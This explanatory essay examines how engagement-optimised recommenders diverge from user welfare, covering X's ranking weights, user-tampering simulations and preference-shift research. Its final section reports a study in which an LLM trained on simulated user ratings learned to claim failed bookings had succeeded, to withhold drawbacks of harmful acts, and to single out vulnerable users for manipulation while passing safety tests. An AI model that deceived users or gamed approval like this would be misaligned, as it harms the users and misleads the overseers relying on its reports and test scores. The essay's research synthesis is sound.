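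The policy had to learn from logs produced by other recommenders, which over-represent the videos those recommenders showed most often. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each logged example by the new policy's probability of showing that video, divided by the old system's probability. If the old system showed a video once in 100 times and the new policy would show it once in 50, each logged example of that video counts double.

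A second correction reflects the fact that users see several videos at once. If the page has room for K videos and the policy's probability of picking a certain one is π, training multiplies its update for that video by

K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹.

With 16 places, the multiplier is close to 16 for a video that the policy hardly ever picks, and about 0.0005 for one that it picks half the time. A video with a 50% chance on each draw is almost certain to appear among the 16, so there is no point in making it more likely, and this leaves room for other good videos. The method increased viewing time in live tests on YouTube, and the music feed that Matveev and colleagues describe uses a later, related method.

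More recent systems, called *generative recommenders*, borrow methods from language models. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), from Meta, treats a user's history as a long sequence, like text, and trains a model to continue it. The largest version has 1.5 trillion parameters and improved the main metrics in live tests by 12.4%. Google's *PLUM* (2025) starts from an existing language model and gives each video a short code. The model then generates the codes of videos to recommend instead of searching a catalogue, and Google has launched it on YouTube. These systems change how a service finds and ranks items, but they still learn from logged behaviour. A model trained to continue viewing histories will learn to suggest what people watched, whether or not they were satisfied with it.

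### What a comment is worth

Watch time at least has a natural unit, but a social feed has to compare likes, comments and shares, and the data doesn't determine how many likes a comment is worth.

In 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal published in 2021, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a share without added text was worth 5, and a substantial comment or a share with text was worth 30. Facebook raised or lowered the points according to how closely the two people interacting were connected.

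Under this scheme, a post with a 20% chance of getting a like earns 0.2 points for it, and a post with a 1% chance of getting a substantial comment earns 0.3. The scheme treats long comments as a sign of a valuable exchange, but people also write them when they are furious. The Washington Post reported that Facebook gave the angry reaction five times the weight of a like from 2017, then cut the weight in stages until it reached zero in September 2020.

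TikTok appears to use a similar sum. The formula in an internal document that The New York Times described in 2021 multiplies each of four predictions by its own weight and adds the results. The predictions are the chances of a like, a comment and a play, and the expected playing time. The newspaper did not report the weights. Meta now publishes "system cards" that describe the predictions behind its feeds, but not the full set of weights.

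### Reading X's weights

X's published weights show the trade-offs in figures. The table compares the August 2026 release with one from shortly after 24 November, as reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a commentator who reads each new version of the code.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | After 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
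| Send the post in a direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

In August, a reply to anyone else's post had a weight of 5, and a repost had a weight of 1.

X's formula multiplies each action's weight by the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take that action, not by the number of times people have already taken it. After the August release, many users concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because the weights for a report and a like are 234 and 0.5 in size. X's engineers added a note to the code to correct this misreading. Antipov reports that the average predicted chance of a report is less than a thousandth that of a like, so for an average post the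 report term subtracts less than half as much as the like term adds.

Rare actions have large weights partly because a small weight would make them irrelevant to the ranking. Copying a link has 40 times the weight of a like, but some of that difference only makes up for how seldom people copy links, so the table doesn't directly measure how much X values each action.

Changes in a weight over time can mislead in the same way. Between August and the later release, the weight of "not interested" fell from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like. Mick says that "not interested" now carries a larger penalty, and its weight did grow by 29%, but the weight of a like grew by 42%.

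### How replies favoured angry posts

Suppose a user's candidates include a holiday photo and a political insult. The model gives the photo a 10% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of "not interested". For the insult, the chances are 3%, 3% and 0.1%. With the ordinary August weights, and ignoring all other predictions, the scores are:

- photo: 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.005 − 43.2 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.053
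- insult: 0.5 × 0.03 + 5 × 0.03 − 43.2 × 0.001 ≈ 0.122

The insult ranks higher, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it and twice as likely to reject it. If it comes from a stranger, X multiplies its score by 0.75, but it still ranks higher, with a score of 0.091. The formula counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one.

Nikita Bier, X's head of product until 2026, has said that this happened on the real site. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes him as saying that the reply prediction was the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, and that X knew angry replies led to more of it. In July 2026, X raised the weight of replies to posts by *mutuals*, people who follow each other. According to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), Bier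 said at the time that the old system had made the replies section feel like a battleground among strangers.

Bier described the change as a 15-fold boost, but in the published code, X adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. If the holiday photo comes from a mutual, its score rises from 0.053 to 0.128, and it overtakes the insult. Bier said the change cut ragebait by about a factor of ten. Engadget's writer had noticed no such improvement, and neither offered data to settle the matter.

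The boost uses the post's author as a rough guide to whether a reply will be friendly. An insult from a mutual follower still gets the boost, and it gains more than the photo does because the user is more likely to reply to the insult.

When a ranking formula gives an action a large weight, people are also tempted to make posts that try to prompt that action. The Knight First Amendment Institute raised this risk in *Twitter showed us its algorithm* when Twitter first published a ranking formula in 2023. In November 2026 X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick thinks this rule is already in force but could not confirm it, because one of the switches that control it is missing from the public code.

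The published code leaves out more than that switch. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X has withheld the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules, so that spammers can't get round them. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the live site runs exactly the published version. The weights are good evidence of how X designed its ranking, but they don't show what any particular user saw.

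### X turns to reading time

In October 2026 Elon Musk announced two changes to X's algorithm that resemble YouTube's move from clicks to watch time. According to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, a new ranking model better predicts how long a user will look at a post, and a new first-stage model searches for posts that people read to the end.

The August code already gave time a small weight. Each predicted second added 0.004 to the score, so a predicted half-minute of reading added 0.12, about as much as a 24% chance of a like. X has not disclosed how much influence the new models have. Musk accompanied the announcement with a chart of the total seconds people spend on X each day, a figure he said was reaching new highs almost daily.

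Like YouTube's change, this one may favour posts worth reading closely over posts that only provoke a quick response. A careful explanation with few likes could now reach more people. But Tom's Guide points out that an outrageous claim or a deliberately suspenseful story can hold a reader's attention for just as long, and a model that predicts seconds of attention scores both kinds of post the same.

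## Where engagement departs from what users want

Ranking posts by predicted seconds of attention makes sense if people spend time on posts because they value them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study what happens when that isn't true. They describe a party guest who absent-mindedly eats most of a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. A guest who had eaten as much salad might have welcomed the refill.

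Their model assumes that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading users' behaviour, not from pursuing profit.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

The model splits each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. The user sees one item at a time. With probability p, an item triggers the impulsive self, and the user continues to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content.

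The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough. Its interest survives each item with probability q, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) items. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. Once the reflective self has had enough, further items bring only the cost, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted items. For a user who opens the app, the expected results are

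- session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it stays away if the expected net value is negative. With v = 2 and W = 1, four feeds compare as follows:

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
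| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds produce sessions of almost the same length, but one gives the user twice the value of the original feed and the other only a tenth of it. A platform that records only session length can't tell them apart. With the fourth feed, a session would last 29 items and leave the user worse off by 9, so the user stops visiting. As the platform makes its content more moreish, engagement climbs steadily and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

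Some moreishness can be worth having, because gripping content is often better. Suppose v starts at 2 and rises by the same amount as p, with q still at 0.9. Net value then rises from 10 to about 14.7 at a p of 0.68, before falling to zero at a p of about 0.95, where sessions are longest.

### When maximising engagement lowers welfare

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions is not the best one for users, it must be more moreish than the best feed, or hold the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. An example of the second problem is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. Similarly, a feed with v = 1.25 and q = 0.95 keeps people for 20 items but is worth only 5, half as much as the original feed. The second problem doesn't require any lack of self-control.

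Engagement is a reasonable target if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. More exactly, suppose p is never above α, and v is always within β of some typical value v₀. Maximising engagement then costs the user at most

2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α),

where T is the session length on the feed that is best for the user. If α and β are both 0.05, v₀ is 2 and T is 10, the loss is at most about 1.1, out of a possible value of about 10.

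A platform can't tell from session lengths alone whether its content meets these conditions. It could ask people how much time they want to spend and compare their answers with the time they do spend. In the model, the difference is the p/(1 − p) unwanted items. But reducing this difference to zero would be the wrong goal, since people who never open the app also have no unwanted use. The platform could also ask people how satisfied they are after each session. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

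The model describes how engagement could mislead but does not measure how often this happens. It assumes that users can accurately predict what a visit will be worth to them, and it treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments by Tromholt and by Allcott and colleagues as evidence that people overuse social media. People induced to stay off social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. The model would predict this for very moreish content. But the participants gave up the whole service, so the experiments can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of having social media at all.

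### Popular items and rare enthusiasts

Engagement can mislead even when people always choose what they value most. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model a service that shows a user two items at each visit. The user picks the better one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 on average to everyone, with some random variation. Niche items are worth −1 to most people but a great deal to a few fans. At first the service does not know who the fans are.

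If the service shows two popular items, about 84% of users pick something. If it replaces one of them with a niche item, the figure falls to 76% among most users and rises to nearly 100% among fans. When fans are rare enough, say one user in 1,000, the service gets the most engagement by never showing niche items. It then never learns who the fans are. Engagement doesn't measure how much the fans lose, because a click counts the same whether the user quite likes an item or loves it.

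Besbes and colleagues propose showing everyone a mixture that includes niche items at first, then dropping those items for users who skip them. With a discount factor of 0.99 and very few fans of niche items, this lowers total engagement by 0.12% and raises total value to users by 53%.

The size of that gain depends on the model's assumption that the average value of a niche item is always zero, so the rarer the fans are, the more each one must value it. With one fan per 1,000 users, a niche item is worth 999 to the fan. The whole improvement goes to that one person, and the other 999 are slightly worse off. Besbes and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with a smoother range of tastes, provided few people liked niche items. Their model still has only two kinds of content, and its users never tire of either. It shows a service could be giving up a lot of value for a tiny gain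 in engagement, but the 53% is not an estimate for any real service.

### What Twitter users said about their tweets

Researchers have to ask a platform's users to find out whether engagement differs from what those users value. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the first ten from a *chronological feed*, which shows posts from followed accounts newest first rather than ranking them by predicted engagement.

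Participants then answered questions about each of these tweets, in random order. They judged the author's emotions, described their own, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged its leaning and whether the author was hostile to the opposing side (*out-group animosity*), and said how it made them feel about their own opponents. The table shows how answers about the ranked tweets differed from answers about the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the chronological answers.

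| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

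In the ranked feed, 62% of the political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed out-group animosity, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed.

Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. In a separate 2023 experiment with nearly 5,000 American users, switching people from the chronological to the ranked feed also raised engagement, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Yet when Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see, they preferred the ranked tweets only slightly overall. The clearest mismatch was in politics, where the ranking favoured angrier tweets and people preferred the tweets from the chronological feed.

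Readers might misjudge an author's tone, especially an opponent's, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets. Its labels gave the same overall pattern.

Other limits are harder to remove. Participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were aged 18 to 34, against 33%) and more often Democrats (56% against 43%). They rated every tweet in turn, whereas people normally scroll past many. The study also covers a single period and measures reactions to individual tweets, not lasting changes in attitude. Finally, the ranking influences the chronological feed too, because people often find accounts to follow through the ranked feed, and people who post may learn to write the kind of tweet it rewards. Both effects could make the two feeds more alike, so the comparison may understate the ranking's effect.

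### Posts that run against users' values

Researchers can also ask people about their values in general instead of about particular posts. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, including tradition, caring and tolerance. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, and the researchers worked out which values made X more likely to promote a post into the For You feed.

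They compared these results with each person's own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values that X's ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
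| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but X tended to promote posts that did not. Across all users, the correlation between users' values and those X promoted was −0.15. When the researchers repeated the study, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The mismatch is well supported for Democrats, but there is little sign of a relationship either way for Republicans.

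Epstein and colleagues think replies are the most likely cause. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions in the study, but the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A system with those weights could respond to an angry reply by showing the user more of whatever provoked it. Young people interviewed for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* also said that when they engaged with a post out of concern, or to support someone, the platform treated this as interest and showed them more of the same.

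The evidence for this explanation is thinner than the evidence for the mismatch. The researchers had 961 labelled interactions from 149 people, of which only 6.8%, or about 65, were replies. They also ran no experiment to test whether replying changes what people see. The posts that drew the most engagement across X fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', which offers a competing explanation. Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that the party difference might come from a larger supply of right-wing posts, or from Democrats arguing more with posts they dislike.

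Likes and reposts made up more than 90% of the interactions in the study, and both tended to match users' values. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a Stanford HAI news article about the study, overstates the findings when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

Nikita Bier responded to this study the day after it came out, admitting that angry replies had fed ragebait on X. His admission supports the researchers' explanation for the system they studied. He also wrote that the finding was "no longer true" after X's July change to reply weights, but the study's data are from 2024, so they can't show whether that change worked. X itself had not formally responded when Engadget covered the study.

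### Findings from inside the companies

In March 2026 the BBC reported on internal research at Meta and accounts from current and former staff at Meta and TikTok. According to The News International's *Inside TikTok-Meta algorithm war*, Meta's researchers wrote in one internal study that the algorithm offered creators a "path that maximizes profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing". They added that these incentives did not appear to fit the company's mission.

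Another internal paper found that bullying and harassment were 75% more common on Instagram Reels, the company's short-video service, than in the main feed. Hate speech was 19% more common, and violence or incitement 7%. According to the BBC's article, as reprinted by MyJoyOnline, these figures refer to comments on Reels, not to the videos the recommender selected, so they are weaker evidence about ranking than they first appear.

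An engineer told the BBC that Meta had wanted more "borderline" content (harmful but legal posts) allowed through "because the stock price is down", according to Mint's *TikTok and Meta's algorithm race compromised safety for engagement, say whistleblowers*. Meta denied that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for financial gain, and TikTok called the claims about its own service fabricated. If the engineer is right, Meta's managers knew that engagement differed from users' happiness and chose engagement anyway, so a better measure of what users want would not have been enough to change the feed.

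### Is behaviour more honest than a survey?

The studies of Twitter and X rely on what people say they want, and people may not be reliable judges of that. Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose more than what they say. Someone who asks for more foreign news but spends every evening on cooking videos may enjoy cooking videos more, and ask for foreign news because it sounds like a better answer.

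*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) tried to reduce this problem in a study of young adults. Participants still clearly distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts they thought an ideal feed should put first. But their choices also reflected views about what other people should see. A person can sincerely want a feed of careful journalism to exist, for the good of society, without much wanting to read it.

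Recommendations based on users' choices can also serve them well, and a service that ignored behaviour would lose that benefit. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated that personalised rankings left consumers much better off than a standard bestseller list, though some gained far more than others.

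Behaviour is an unclear guide to what users want because a person's actions can conflict. Someone might scroll until two in the morning and delete the app at breakfast. In Epstein and colleagues' data, the accounts people followed and the posts they liked and reposted tended to match the values they stated in a survey, while their replies did not. If people had answered the survey only to look good, their answers should not have matched so much of what they did. The conflict is largely between quick reactions and more deliberate choices, and a survey can help show which to trust.

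Survey answers also seem to contain information about later behaviour. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make people more likely to keep coming back. Clicks can't express some wishes at all. *The Missing Link* points out that readers may want fact-checked or editorially independent news but have no way of recognising it when the source is unfamiliar. The paper concludes that engagement ranking captures part of what users value, not that it works against all their interests.

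Stated preference is also an imperfect proxy. The young adults in the news study thought about the balance of the whole feed, which nobody can judge by rating one post at a time. Stated preferences may also favour posts that are pleasant for the reader but no better for anyone else. Milli and colleagues ranked about twenty tweets for each person by how much that person wanted to see them. The top ten were less angry and less hostile than Twitter's selection. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before.

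## Systems that influence the people they learn from

Surveys and clicks both record what people want at one moment, but tastes change, and a recommender can help change them. Someone who keeps seeing chess videos may come to enjoy chess. The recommender then learns from that person's new behaviour and offers more chess. This is a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which a system's outputs change the behaviour it later learns from.

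Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the 1999 theorem on reward shaping, argues that such loops create an incentive to change people. In a World Economic Forum podcast, he said that a recommender can send people a chain of content that makes them click more readily on whatever it sends later. This gets more clicks than sending them what already interests them, and he attributes the gain to people becoming more predictable. The software represents each user as a list of items shown and clicked, and training strengthens whatever sequence of items brings more clicks in the long run. It doesn't need to understand people or aim to radicalise them to have this effect.

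For a recommender system to learn to influence people in ways that increase engagement, its recommendations must change how they behave later. Some of these changes must increase engagement, perhaps because the service has more content that suits people after they change. Training must credit a recommendation with clicks that come much later. And the effect must be large enough for the system to detect among the other causes of changes in behaviour.

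### When changing the user pays

Suppose a recommender can show a user either ordinary or provocative content in each session. Ordinary content yields 10 minutes of watching. Provocative content yields 8, but each time it has a 20% chance of permanently changing the user into someone who watches for 20 minutes a session. The discount factor is 0.9.

Showing ordinary content forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. A user who has already changed is worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200. If V is the value of showing provocative content until the user changes, then

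V = 8 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × V),

which gives V = 44/0.28, or about 157. A system that learns from long-run reward therefore chooses provocation. A system that considers only the current session compares 10 minutes with 8 and chooses ordinary content.

The result doesn't require a very long horizon or a high chance of changing the user. With these numbers, provocation has a higher value than ordinary content at any discount factor above 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, its value is higher as long as the chance of changing the user is more than about 2.2% per session. The change doesn't have to be permanent either. If it lasted two sessions, provocation would be worth about 111, but if it lasted only one, the value would drop to 98, below that of ordinary content.

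The calculation also doesn't determine whether the change is bad for the user. The numbers could be the same for a music service that persuades someone to listen to a few operas they find difficult, after which they love opera.

Many deployed recommenders have much shorter horizons than this example. Even the YouTube policy that Minmin Chen and colleagues trained was rewarded for only a few hours of later viewing, so it received no credit for a change that appeared weeks later.

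### Short horizons may not be enough

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that the way engineers tune a system can bring back the incentive that a short horizon seems to remove. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. An incentive to cause such a shift is *hidden* if training would not lead the system to act on it, even though acting on it would improve the system's results.

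The test of whether the incentive stays hidden was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point immediately and costs a full point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should consider only the immediate reward and defect. If it mostly cooperates, the long-term incentive has influenced its training.

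Agents with a simple training method defected, as intended. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many versions of an agent at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Versions that happened to cooperate tended to score better, so they were copied more often, even though each version's own training ignored the future. Large populations often ended up cooperating.

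Even Q-learning, the table-based method from the pricing experiments, sometimes failed without any population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous move, so when it cooperated, it had mostly just cooperated the turn before, and rewards were higher. It therefore credited the current move with rewards that the previous move had caused.

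Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Its users grew more interested in whatever topic appeared at the top of the page, and they came back more often if they liked that topic. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. A service's predictions can thus improve because some users leave, even if nobody's interests change.

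The researchers built both kinds of change into the simulation, so their results show that a tuning method can strengthen such changes, but not that real news services cause them. They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which repeatedly moves the copies between separate groups of users so that no copy benefits from the changes it has caused. It largely worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated recommender.

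Companies make a similar selection when they choose ranking formulas by experiment. If a test runs for months and each formula keeps the same users throughout, a formula that happens to turn its users into heavier viewers will tend to win, even if its engineers trained it only to predict the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not test this case, but the selection would work the same way.

### A simulated recommender that polarised its users

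Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term *user tampering* for a recommender that influences people's opinions as part of a policy for increasing later engagement. They call tampering *learnable* if recommendations can change a user's opinions and some of those changes would raise the reward. A recommender *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This comparison is useful because every recommender influences people to some extent.

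In one simulation, a Q-learning agent recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Each article from the opposing side makes users more likely to click articles from their own side, until that chance reaches 75%. This rule simplifies findings that contact with opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

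With left-wing users, the agent learned a plan in three stages:

- In roughly the first quarter, it recommended mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses revealed the user's leaning.
- In the second quarter, it recommended mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked but which strengthened their preference for left-wing ones.
- In the second half, it recommended mostly left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks.

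The agent treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. It showed centrists, whose preferences it couldn't usefully change, articles that matched their existing tastes. It also used the three-stage plan on types of user that did not appear in training.

Nobody programmed this plan, so the experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can discover manipulation when it works. But the researchers had built in the polarising effect, and nothing else influenced the users. A much cruder policy earned a similar total reward. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the source with the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the manipulative policy although a safer one was nearly as good. The small difference in reward also means that manipulation gained the agent little,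 and a real recommender would have to find a similarly small advantage in far noisier data.

One possible remedy is to judge recommendations by a fixed model of what the user liked at the start, so that changing the user's preferences doesn't improve the system's score. But people also change for their own reasons, and someone who became interested in politics would keep getting recommendations based on their old preferences.

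### Estimating the shift in advance

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) try to allow for natural change in users' preferences. They propose that, before deploying a new recommender, designers estimate how it would change users. A model learns from past logs how users' choices developed under earlier recommenders, then simulates how the same users would develop under the new one.

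The designers compare users' resulting preferences with those they had at the start and those they would develop if they saw random recommendations, a rough substitute for having no recommender. During training, the recommender is rewarded for engagement and for showing items that users would have valued under either of these sets of preferences. This penalises it for moving users' preferences far from both.

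In a test of the idea, simulated users' tastes drifted towards whatever the service made it convenient to like. Users with certain tastes also made more predictable choices, so the recommender could gain by moving users towards those tastes. The table shows the total value of the items that users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
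|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the one-step version, but its items had slightly negative value when judged by users' original preferences. The one-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less far, so a short horizon did not prevent the shift.

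The penalty kept users much closer to both reference points, partly because training rewarded exactly those two scores. It also cut engagement by 30% compared with the unpenalised long-horizon system. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

These figures come from an idealised test in which the researchers knew exactly how users' preferences changed. When they used a model learned from logs instead, it still ranked the unpenalised and penalised long-horizon systems in the right order, but it underestimated the damage, putting the unpenalised system's score under initial preferences at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. Real users would be harder to model than these simulated ones.

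### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides evidence of a feedback loop on a live service. It analyses an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. To reduce unhealthy late-night use, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was time to sleep.

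The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group and raised the ranking scores of the reminder videos in their feeds between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. Each user's boost ended once a reminder appeared in their feed. The researchers sampled 100,000 people from the treatment group and 100,000 from the rest, all of whom had been active on the first day. In the treatment group, 18.5% received a reminder, compared with 2.3% in the control group.

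The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. The first column of the table compares the whole treatment group with the control group during the campaign. The second is an estimate for people who received a reminder only because of the boost.

| Measure | Whole treatment group | People who received a reminder because of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +14.75% | +92.85% |
| Total use | +2.18% | +13.51% |
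| Time spent playing videos | +2.71% | +16.77% |

The increase outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the campaign uncovered unmet demand. On their account, the recommender had underestimated how much some users would enjoy celebrity videos and related entertainment. It rarely showed them such videos, so it collected few responses that could have corrected the mistake. When the boost forced it to show more of these videos, people responded well, and the recommender learned from those responses and kept offering similar content.

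Several findings fit this explanation. After the campaign, the mix of videos in the treatment group's feeds still differed from the control group's. Games took up a 3.9% larger share, and books a 2.4% smaller one. Categories popular with fans of celebrity content generally gained the most. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change, and neither did total use among people who never opened the app late at night.

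The researchers inferred from these changes that the recommender had learned, but did not observe its internal updates. Some details fit that explanation less well. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than the share of games. The researchers also expected feeds to change most among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates were consistent with this, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The recommender also uses the time of day, so people who stayed up later for any reason might have received a different mix of content. The reminders may also have acted as advertisements for celebrity content. Luo and colleagues argue that advertising alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but they don't rule it out.

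The evidence for the increase is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. The main analysis overstates its precision by treating each day of a user's activity as a separate observation, but the late-night effect is large enough to remain even under a severe correction.

If the researchers' explanation is right, the experiment supports only part of Russell's argument. It shows a deployed recommender learning from behaviour that its own feed had prompted, with effects that lasted for weeks. But the platform's staff chose the reminders, so they were not part of a long-term plan by the recommender. The recommender then discovered tastes that people already had, and did not need to change them. The study did not measure sleep or satisfaction, so it can't show whether people were glad of the extra videos.

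### Assistants trained on approval

A chat assistant can influence people more directly than a feed can, because it writes its own content and adapts it to each person. Developers can also train assistants on users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such training might teach. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

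In one setting, users asked a model for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when they heard about the error, and they couldn't see what had happened. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of the trip instead.

In another set-up, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. This resembles the two-state example, because the model changed what users did and then received better ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

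In a third setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use or violence. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement to give in, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It relied on background descriptions that hinted at whether a user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these clues may be clearer than those in real conversations. Still, testing on typical users would reveal little wrong, and the manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

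The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety examples throughout training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some cases the trained model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

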